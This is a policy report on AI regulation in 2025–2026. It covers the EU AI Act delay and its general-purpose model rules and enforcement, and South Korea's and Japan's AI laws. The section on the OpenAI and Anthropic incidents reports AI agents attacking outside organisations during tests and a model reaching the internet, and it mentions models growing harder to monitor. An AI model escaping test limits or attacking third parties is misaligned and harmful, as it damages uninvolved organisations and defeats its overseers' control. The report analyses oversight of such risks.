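Only one standard had been published by the original deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July as the first to support the AI Act. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work to comply with the Act. The draft cybersecurity standard only reached consultation in May, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* lists publication for January 2027.

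After a standard is published, the European Commission must still review it and list it in the Official Journal before companies get the presumption of conformity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records the first standard as in force from 14 October 2026, but being in force doesn't by itself give companies that presumption.

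So the Commission was right about the facts. In August 2026 the company with the ranking program would have had a standard for organising its compliance work but none for securing its software. Standards are voluntary, so it could still have complied, but a firm with 60 employees would have found that much harder than a large one.

The standards bodies were late, but member states had also been slow to appoint their supervisory authorities, and the Commission had missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* reported that the Commission had extended the consultation on these guidelines to 23 July. Public authorities had therefore caused part of the problem they cited as a reason for delay, and the people who lost protection had not contributed to it.

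Speed also has a drawback. Private organisations write the standards that will largely determine what the Act's general duties mean in practice. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make sure that these organisations work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The first draft and the final law

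The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) was weaker in several ways than the text lawmakers adopted.

| Subject | Commission's draft, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that support was ready, with a latest date | Fixed at the draft's latest dates |
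| Staff knowledge of AI | No duty on companies; governments would encourage it | Softer duty on companies |
| Registration of exempt systems | Dropped | Kept, with fewer details |
| Sensitive data for bias checks | Allowed where necessary | Allowed where strictly necessary |
| Marking by existing systems | 6 more months | 4 more months |
| Sexual images and child abuse material | No new ban | Two new bans |
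| AI Office's new powers | Commission to specify them later | Set out in the law |
| Machinery | Stays directly under the Act | Moved to the machinery law |
| "Safety component" | No change | Narrower |

The Parliament and the Council softened the draft mainly for manufacturers and strengthened it on most other subjects.

Their choice of fixed dates is harder to judge. Under the draft, the duties could have started earlier if standards and guidance had been ready. For hiring software, the Commission would have had to confirm this before 2 June 2027 for the duties to start before the final date of 2 December. The cybersecurity standard was not due until January and a review was to follow, so the duties might have started a few months earlier at most. Fixed dates ruled out that earlier start but gave companies a date they could plan for. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital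 Omnibus* (2025) had warned that the draft's uncertain timing could make the rules more complicated.

### Delay or deregulation

In November 2025, before the Commission published its draft, 127 civil society organisations, including trade unions, said the wider digital package would be the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history. They were also objecting to proposed changes to privacy law that are not in the AI Omnibus, so they were not judging the law that passed.

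In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had called for a two-year pause. Clancy reported that banks welcomed the extra time for high-risk systems. Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the law was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and reducing red tape. Michael McNamara, the other, said it extended some deadlines while preserving the Act's structure.

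The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* argued that the draft was practical optimisation rather than deregulation, because it didn't reopen the political compromises behind the Act. That description was fair for the changed dates but not for the whole draft, which would also have removed the duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. The description fits the final law less well, because lawmakers reopened the treatment of machinery and the definition of a safety component.

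The Commission's case has a similar weakness. It called its amendments technical and said there were no policy options worth comparing in an impact assessment. It still estimated savings of about €297 million to €433 million, but didn't estimate what applicants, borrowers or patients would lose during the delay. It also said the draft wouldn't change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same systems and requirements remained. But delaying protection from August 2026 to December 2027 weakens the right to it, and weakens it further if some systems sold in between never have to comply.

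From the other side, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act overregulates and is too demanding on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only gained time. Because Raposo wanted lighter rules, this assessment is some evidence against the charge of deregulation.

Late standards justify delaying the high-risk duties, though not necessarily by 16 months. They don't explain why lawmakers softened the duty on staff knowledge or cut details from the register. Those changes are minor deregulation. The exemption for systems launched during the delay could turn out to be the larger loss. Lawmakers could have avoided it by postponing the duties but keeping August 2026 as the cut-off, so that systems launched after that date would have had to comply once the standards were ready.

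### The chance of a second delay

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* says members of the Parliament chose fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty. The dates remove one source of doubt, because the duties will start without a further decision by the Commission. To postpone the duties again, the Commission would have to propose another law and win a majority in both the Parliament and the Council.

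That was also true of the original date. When the companies asked for a pause in July 2025, a Commission spokesperson said it would not stop the clock, grant a grace period or pause the rules. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay, which became law in time. The draft's flexible system had the same final dates, so choosing fixed dates added no protection against a later extension.

The standards are a better guide to the risk. The preamble to the Omnibus says the Commission should have supporting measures in place in time to avoid further delays, but nothing happens automatically if it doesn't. Several of the Commission's deadlines fall late, including 1 August 2027 for guidelines on AI in products and 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring systems after sale. The September deadline is three months before the duties start for hiring software.

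If a second delay took as long to pass as the first, it would have to be proposed by about spring 2027. By then the cybersecurity standard should have been published, and the Commission should have begun listing standards in the Official Journal. If neither has happened, companies can repeat the argument that worked in 2026, and the fixed date will give lawmakers little reason to reject it.

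## The EU rules on general-purpose models that kept their dates

When lawmakers passed the AI Omnibus, they kept a large part of the AI Act's 2024 timetable, the dates for general-purpose models. Providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. These are the EU rules closest to frontier safety, so they are the best European evidence against the view that governments gave up safety for growth. The strength of that evidence depends on what companies and the AI Office did after those dates.

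### The calls to stop the clock

In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the AI rules confusing and said the EU should pause them. On 3 July more than 40 company heads asked in a letter for a two-year delay to both the high-risk rules and the rules on general-purpose models. The signatories included Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French developer and one of the few European companies that build large general-purpose models. Lawmakers later postponed only the high-risk rules.

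The companies had a reasonable complaint about timing. The AI Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025, but there was still no final text a month before the duties were due to start. The Commission still refused the delay within a day, then produced its guidance in a hurry. The Code of Practice came out on 10 July. Guidelines on which companies the rules cover followed on 18 July, as EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) reported. The template for summarising training data appeared on 24 July, nine days before companies had to start using it, which the law firm Slaughter and May called "just in time".

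Four months later, in November 2025, the Commission treated missing standards as a reason to propose postponing the high-risk rules. The difference is partly practical, since the general-purpose rules affect a few dozen providers, many of them large, and the Act already spared them fines for the first year. The high-risk rules affect far more companies, including small ones that rely on standards to know what to do. But the Commission had kept the general-purpose date that summer despite late guidance, so lateness can't fully explain the proposed postponement.

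### Which models the rules cover

Under the Commission's guidelines, the rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act's threshold for models with systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25.

A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). Two invented models show the scale:

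- 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^10 × 2×10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23. This model is just large enough to count as general-purpose.
- 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens: 6 × 2×10^11 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25. This one is just large enough for the law to presume systemic risk.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which matters because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

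The table sets out what providers owe and who gets to see the result.

| Duty | Providers that owe it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All, except for most open-source models | AI Office, on request |
| Information for firms that build on the model | All, except for most open-source models | Those firms |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | All | No general duty to publish it |
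| Summary of the training data | All | The public |
| Evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Systemic risk only | AI Office |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Systemic risk only | AI Office |
| Reporting serious incidents | Systemic risk only | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Cybersecurity of the model and its physical infrastructure | Systemic risk only | AI Office |

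The copyright policy must cover how the company respects opt-outs, which authors and publishers can use to exclude their work from data mining. The requirements for this policy and the data summary also apply to open-source developers.

Only the data summary has to be public, so outsiders can check fairly easily whether companies comply with that rule, which is meant mainly for copyright owners. They have no comparable way to check compliance with the rules on dangerous capabilities.

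### Two models released six months apart

Lawmakers gave models already on the market two extra years to comply. Suppose two companies each released a model above the systemic-risk threshold, model A in March 2025 and model B in September 2025.

| | Model A, March 2025 | Model B, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission about its compute | By 2 August 2027 | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold |
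| Documentation and copyright policy | By 2 August 2027 | By release |
| Public summary of training data | By 2 August 2027 | By release |
| Evaluation, risk reduction and cybersecurity | By 2 August 2027 | From release, with the groundwork done earlier |
| Reporting serious incidents | By 2 August 2027 | From release |
| Earliest date for a fine | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

Model B's provider spent its first eleven months in a grace period. If it published no data summary, it was breaking the law from the day of release, but the Commission could only ask it to publish one. Model A's provider had no obligations under these rules during that time, so if thieves had stolen the model in November 2025, the Act would not have required the company to tell the AI Office.

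This extra time is more generous than it looks, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds on the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as one model. The company could keep improving model A through 2026 and argue that it was still the March 2025 model. But frontier developers replace their models every few months, often with newly trained ones that must meet all the obligations from release. By late 2026 the extra time mostly protected models that were no longer at the frontier. The main exceptions are older open-weight models, which stay in circulation as long as people keep copies.

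Unlike the exemption for older high-risk systems, this one has an end date even for a company that changes nothing.

### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out what a provider must achieve but gives little detail about how, and the Code of Practice provides that detail. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and finished the Code in July. Nearly a thousand participants commented, including developers, academics and campaign groups.

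Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers. The third, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to do roughly the following:

1. Write a framework setting out how it will judge and control severe risks, and send it to the AI Office.
2. Test each model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
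3. Compare the results with risk levels it set in advance, and hold the model back or add safeguards if the risk is too high.
4. Protect the model from theft, including by its own staff.
5. Give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.
6. Keep watching the model afterwards and report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

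The company also has to bring in independent evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one it has already assessed. As in the Seoul commitments of 2024, each company decides for itself how much risk is too much. The Code adds a public authority that can read the company's reasoning and, since August 2026, act on it.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's underlying duties are binding, so a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

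The Commission also said that, for the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they hadn't carried out all their commitments straight after signing. This didn't change the law, because companies couldn't be fined in that year anyway, but the Commission was telling them that they could take their time.

### Whether the drafts became softer

The experts did loosen the rules on discrimination. The second draft of the Code, from December 2024, required signatories to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. In the third, the experts moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. In the final Code, only the four risks in step 2 are compulsory for every model. Companies still have to think about other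 possible risks, including those to fundamental rights, when they decide what else to assess.

This came a few weeks after Britain decided to take bias out of UK AISI's remit. In both places, officials or their experts demoted discrimination and kept loss of control. Both changes only partly fit the reading of the turn as a narrowing.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argued that the Commission had significantly diluted the data template by accepting broad ranges where precise figures on the size, make-up and origin of the data would have been more useful. The paper compared the template with Open Future's own blueprint. That comparison shows that the Commission could have required more, but not that it had planned to do so and backed down.

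### What companies published before and after

Before August 2025, a typical developer described its training data in a few lines of a model card, the document that accompanies a release. Maynard, who tracks these disclosures on a personal website, gives the usual wording as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information, licensed data" and data the company generated itself. Under the new template, a provider must give the sources and approximate amounts of its data and explain how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

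For several months the duty made little visible difference at the largest companies. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI that used the template. Open Future found that three signatories of the Code had released new models without meeting the standard. In March 2026, nearly eight months after the duty began, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported that only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models.

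Maynard's list then grew quickly, reaching eleven models by the summer, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not yet used the template, though xAI filed in July, according to a later post by Maynard (2026). On 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and estimated that 20 models still lacked one, excluding models that have until 2027 to comply.

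The March figure counts providers and the August one counts summaries, so the increase is smaller than a jump from 4 to 39, though still large. A preliminary count in *GPAI Training Transparency*, also by the AI Accountability Lab, had put the number of missing summaries at 46.

Many companies probably waited until they could be penalised for ignoring the duty. A lack of time to prepare is a weaker explanation, because Microsoft and the much smaller Hugging Face filled in the form for the Phi and SmolLM3 models on Maynard's list, and the frontier developers have far more money and staff than Hugging Face.

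These figures are good evidence that a duty without visible enforcement may change little, which is a common objection to treating rules that take effect on time as proof of substance. The EU had kept to its dates by March 2026, but most of the important companies had not published a summary using the template. But the same figures count against the stronger objection that the rules were only for show, because the summaries appeared as the enforcement date approached. If lawmakers had postponed that date along with the high-risk rules, companies would have had little reason to publish when they did.

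In a peer-reviewed assessment of the training data summaries, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz of the AI Accountability Lab's project found vague and incomplete information that was of limited use to copyright owners. Maynard points out that every figure comes from the companies, that nobody has audited them, and that the size bands are too broad to compare providers' data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares such disclosures to nutrition labels and warns that they may leave out what people need, may not be enforced, or may be read without changing anything. The EU has begun to address enforcement. WilmerHale notes that the Commission doesn't plan to check individual works in the training data, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel.

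The effect on safety practice is harder to measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks for severe risks before August 2025, though no law required it. Under the Code, they send such frameworks to the AI Office and publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce a risk. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 required large developers to publish frameworks, so a new or better document after that date may have nothing to do with the EU rules. The AI Office might know whether testing improved, but it has published no comparison.

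### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

Enforcement started on time, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed it a day later. Officials also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers at AI companies and for firms that build on other companies' models.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, matches the powers to the articles of the Act. The last column shows what use the Commission had publicly made of them by early December.

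| Power | Article | Public use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | 91 | Yes, from 24 August |
| Evaluate a model and demand access to it | 92 | None announced |
| Order a company to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | None announced |
| Fine a provider | 101 | None announced |

The AI Office used the first power three weeks after gaining it. It sent formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen described the contents to Euractiv two days later. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing their models. They also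 asked how much access outside evaluators get, what the company does with their advice, and how it monitors a model's use after release.

The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had published no data summary or had ignored earlier informal questions. So it started with the companies whose failure anyone could see, which fits the pattern in the summaries. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request, and can face a fine if it ignores that too.

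### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The powers took effect within weeks of their first serious test, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. According to Euractiv, OpenAI did notify the EU of the hack under the Act, so the duty to report incidents had some effect, though less than Benifei wanted.

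The Commission's language then became much tougher. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. He also said the AI Act was "fully enforced", which was an overstatement because the high-risk duties were still more than a year away and the Commission had opened no case against any model provider.

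OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, but officials found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on Euronews reporting. The AI Office's legal power made a practical difference here. UK AISI tests some of the same companies' models by agreement and can only ask again if a company gives it less than it wants.

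Officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

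Critics find this too slow. Axel Voss, who had fought to keep the AI Liability Directive, said enforcement was not at the level he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups had sent a letter urging Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use them firmly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to influence enforcement for years.

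Four months without a formal case is normal for EU digital law, though. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, began to apply to the largest ones in late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, that December and fined the company two years later. At the same pace, a fine under the AI Act would come in late 2028. That pace may be acceptable for a social network, whose design changes slowly, but OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have replaced the models in question several times by then. The power to order changes to a model is therefore more useful for safety than the power to fine, but the Commission has not yet ordered any.

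US political pressure could slow enforcement further. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules for large platforms. Action against OpenAI or Anthropic, which are also American, could draw a similar reaction.

### Whether the Act covers an escape from a test

The Commission may also lack the legal authority to punish what happened in July. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exemption covers the two incidents, because both happened during tests. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times also called the OpenAI case a murky area for enforcement.

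The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a different theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of a model, as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. But the article applies to companies that already provide such a model, and a court could decide that their duties don't extend to a later, unreleased model.

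The dispute matters beyond these two companies because developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and some of the most serious risks of losing control arise in that period. If the exemption prevails, the EU's rules on frontier models would start to apply only after much of the danger had passed. The EU would then have the same gap that British MPs listed as "internal use", even though it had legislated.

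Verification is another weak point. In November the research groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, such as how much compute they used and how their evaluations turned out. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, and to go beyond information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The AI Office has had the legal right to run its own evaluations since August. It could start by repeating a few of the companies' tests from the model reports it already receives and checking whether the results match.

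## The Korean and Japanese laws that took effect with light penalties or none

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the date lawmakers had set in 2024. Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the Act was fully in force by that September. Both laws promote the AI industry. The Korean Act also places duties on companies, but the science ministry has said it will mostly not enforce them until at least January 2027. The Japanese Act gives nearly all of its tasks to the government.

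### What the Korean Act requires

The Act applies to companies that develop and provide AI and to those that build products or services on another company's AI. An online shop whose customer chatbot runs on someone else's model therefore has duties under the Act. The lawyer 이광욱 (2026) explains in a column for the news site iNews24 that a company doesn't take on these duties merely because its staff use a chatbot to summarise documents. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the Act also covers foreign companies.

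The Seoul law firm behind Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets out the duties and the penalties:

| Duty | Who owes it | What they must do | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Providers of generative or high-impact AI | Tell users beforehand that the product runs on AI | Fine of up to ₩30 million |
| Labelling | Providers of generative AI | Mark the output as AI-generated | Order to correct |
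| High-impact AI | Providers of AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring and loans | Manage risks, explain results, protect users and have people supervise the system | Order to correct |
| Frontier safety | Providers of very large models that meet two further conditions | Assess and reduce risks, and report the results to the ministry | No direct fine |
| Domestic representative | Large foreign providers with no office in South Korea | Appoint someone in the country to deal with the ministry | Fine of up to ₩30 million |

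The ministry can also fine a company that disobeys an order to stop or correct a breach. A fine of ₩30 million (about US$20,000) is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of ₩1 trillion, whereas the EU can fine a model provider up to 3%.

The labelling rules depend on what the AI produces and where that output goes. For most content, companies can choose between a label people can see or hear and a hidden one that software can read. Realistic fakes of people or events need a label that users can clearly recognise. Chambers reports that the ministry revised its guidelines before the launch to allow more flexible labelling for content that stays inside a service, such as a chat or a game, than for files that users can download or share.

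AI counts as high-impact if its use is on the Act's list and it can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The company decides this itself before launch and can ask the ministry to confirm it. If the AI is high-impact, the company must publish the main points of its plans for managing risks and explaining results, and keep its records for five years. An assessment of the AI's effect on basic rights is optional, though public bodies must give priority to products that have had one.

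Companies that sell hiring software have had these duties in South Korea since January 2026, almost two years before the EU's postponed equivalents are due to start.

### The threshold for frontier models

The decree sets the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the EU's figure for models with systemic risk. Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a critique for the Stimson Center in Washington, describes it as a number of operations per second. It is actually the total over the whole of training, so a slow computer can reach it if it runs for long enough. By the usual approximation, a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text would just qualify:

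6 × 10^12 × 1.7×10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26

The South Korean rule applies only to models that are large enough, use cutting-edge technology and are likely to have a wide and significant effect on basic rights. A provider can accept that its model is large enough and still dispute either of the other two conditions. The EU, by contrast, presumes systemic risk from size alone.

In a September 2026 report for the Newsis agency, *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, 윤 (2026) compared the Korean rule with calls by American AI companies to slow frontier development. Both add safety requirements once a model passes a threshold. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed outside evaluation at each step, whereas a provider in South Korea assesses its own model and sends the ministry the results.

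### Uncertainty about who is covered

By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, according to a report in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Of these, 212 were about notices and labels, and 117 were about whether a system was high-impact. One complaint was that hidden watermarks save companies little trouble, because the guidelines also require at least one written or spoken notice.

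A harder problem is AI that a company uses only internally but that affects outsiders. At a seminar on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that assesses loan applications with AI it built itself. The bank might argue that it provides customers only with loans, so it doesn't "provide" AI and need not tell applicants about it (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, ZDNet Korea). Applicants who don't know about the AI can hardly challenge its decision.

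Kang wanted the law to rule out that interpretation, which leaves out internal AI, but did not say it was correct. Shin & Kim take the opposite view. Their example of a company with several sets of duties is one that develops generative AI and offers loan screening. Business groups have also read the Act broadly. 박 (2026) reports in *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* that in October the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes and objected that AI used only inside a company faced the same rules as services for customers. The ministry could settle the question with a clearer definition. The answer matters because the high-impact rules are meant for users such as banks and employers.

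### What the grace period covers

Startups and some lawmakers had pressed for more time, and the science ministry responded with a grace period of at least one year. Accounts differ on whether the grace period covers only fines or also investigations.

It covers both. Shin & Kim, who summarise the ministry's two press releases on the subject, list fact-finding investigations, corrective orders and fines. Yoo (2026) reported the same in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, published the day before the Act took effect. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US government's guide for exporters, also says this.

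The narrower version of the grace period, which covers only fines, comes from earlier plans, namely the ministry's papers of September 2025 and the November draft that Lee describes. On 29 October, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told lawmakers he was also considering a grace period for investigations because startups were worried about them, according to Asia Business Daily. By January 2026 the ministry had included investigations in the grace period.

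Suspending investigations as well as fines made the grace period much broader. Under the Act, officials enforce the labelling and high-impact duties through orders, with fines only for companies that disobey them. If the ministry had suspended only fines, officials could still have examined a bank's loan system and ordered changes. Without investigations, they will rarely find out that a system needs changing.

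The ministry kept an exception for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The reports by 조 and 김 on how the Act was working in the autumn describe confusion among companies but mention no investigation or fine, so there is no sign that officials have used the exception.

Legally, this delays enforcement but not the duties themselves. The Act, passed in December 2024, allowed fines from 22 January 2026, but the ministry later decided not to impose them. By contrast, the EU's original law included a first year without fines for model providers. The Korean delay is also easier to change, because the ministry can end or continue it without a new law.

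By early December, the ministry did not appear to have announced an extension beyond January 2027. It may not need to, because "at least one year" sets a minimum but no end date. In July, Lee treated an extension as an open question and recommended phasing in enforcement with higher fines instead.

### Changes to the Korean Act

The National Assembly passed a set of amendments to the Act on 30 December 2025, three weeks before it took effect. Some changes applied from the first day and the rest from 21 July 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The draft decree for the July changes was entirely about promotion:

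- Public bodies are to give priority to AI products when they buy goods and services.
- The state can help people such as jobseekers and the elderly to pay for AI services.
- Ministries can use a public venture capital fund to support AI startups.
- Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with state support.

The Korea Legislation Research Institute's outline of the current Act (2026) shows the same pattern. All three articles with inserted numbers are in the chapter on technology and industry, and the articles on companies' duties, investigations and fines remain.

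안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that lawmakers then proposed nine more amendments between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents can do, and a third would extend the high-impact rules to AI that assigns work or manages staff. A fourth would instead loosen the Act by exempting simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling. None had become law when 안 wrote.

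On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence and security, which the Act doesn't cover (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The decision makes further changes to the Act likely, but does not settle whether they will make it stricter.

### What the Japanese Act does

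The AI Promotion Act creates no licences, mandatory labels or risk reports. It tells companies to cooperate with the government's AI policy but sets no penalty if they refuse. Its main instruments are these:

| Instrument | What the government does | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Strategic Headquarters | The prime minister and all other ministers coordinate policy | None directly |
| Basic plan (Article 18) | The cabinet sets tasks for ministries | None directly |
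| Guidelines (Article 13) | Officials describe appropriate ways to develop and use AI | Voluntary |
| Research and studies (Article 16) | Officials examine misuse of AI and respond to it | Advice or guidance, with no fine for ignoring it |

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to enforcement. If people use an AI service to make sexual deepfakes, for example, officials can study what happened and advise the company on how to prevent it. But they can't use the article to search the company's offices or force it to hand over a model, as the EU's AI Office can in some cases.

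In its Basic Plan of December 2025, the Government of Japan told the Cabinet Office and other ministries to study deepfakes and similar misuse under Article 16 and to respond to the risks. It is unclear whether officials have since taken up a case against a particular company.

Hogan Lovells' *Post Election Japan* says existing laws on privacy, intellectual property and consumer protection still apply to AI. The firm thinks foreign companies in Japan have more to fear from losing customers than from fines. The security standards for the government's own AI platform could become what other buyers expect. That would give companies a commercial reason to test their systems, but only if they want those customers. The Cabinet Office also consulted on principles and a voluntary code for generative AI, covering intellectual property, transparency and companies' own governance.

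### What the Basic Plan commits ministries to do

The Basic Plan assigns dozens of tasks, most of them about spreading AI or building more of it. These are the ones most likely to affect the rules for companies:

| Body | Task |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | Study misuse under Article 16, prepare guidelines and review existing regulations |
| Economy ministry | Lead work on who should be liable when AI causes harm |
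| Communications ministry | Support technology that identifies AI-generated content |
| National Police Agency | Improve the response to fraud and cyberattacks that use AI |
| Personal Information Protection Commission | Examine the consent rules for personal data used in AI development, and prepare a bill |

The Government of Japan's commitments are loose. Most use verbs such as "promote", "support" and "consider", and few have a deadline. For example, ministries only have to consider an appropriate framework for liability. The headquarters is to set benchmarks, monitor progress and normally revise the plan every year, so a ministry that does nothing should at least have to explain why to the prime minister.

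The only bill named in the plan is the one on personal data, which the commission is to submit to parliament early. It is partly meant to make AI development easier where the work counts as producing statistics, although the commission must also look at how to ensure that companies comply with the rules. The most specific legislative promise in the plan could therefore loosen a binding rule, and it is not matched by a promise of a new duty for AI developers.

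### A chatbot with two million daily users

Suppose an American company runs a chatbot that uses its own model to produce text, images and video. The company has no office in South Korea or Japan. In the last three months of 2025, the chatbot averaged two million daily users in each country.

| Question | South Korea | Japan, under the AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need a local representative? | Yes | No |
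| Must it tell users that they are dealing with AI? | Yes, unless that is obvious | No |
| Must it label its images and videos? | Yes | No |
| Must it report on the risks of its model? | Only if the model meets all three frontier conditions | No |
| What is the highest fine? | ₩30 million for a missing notice, and the same for a missing representative | None |
| What if it does nothing in December 2026? | Probably nothing, unless serious harm occurs | Officials may offer advice |

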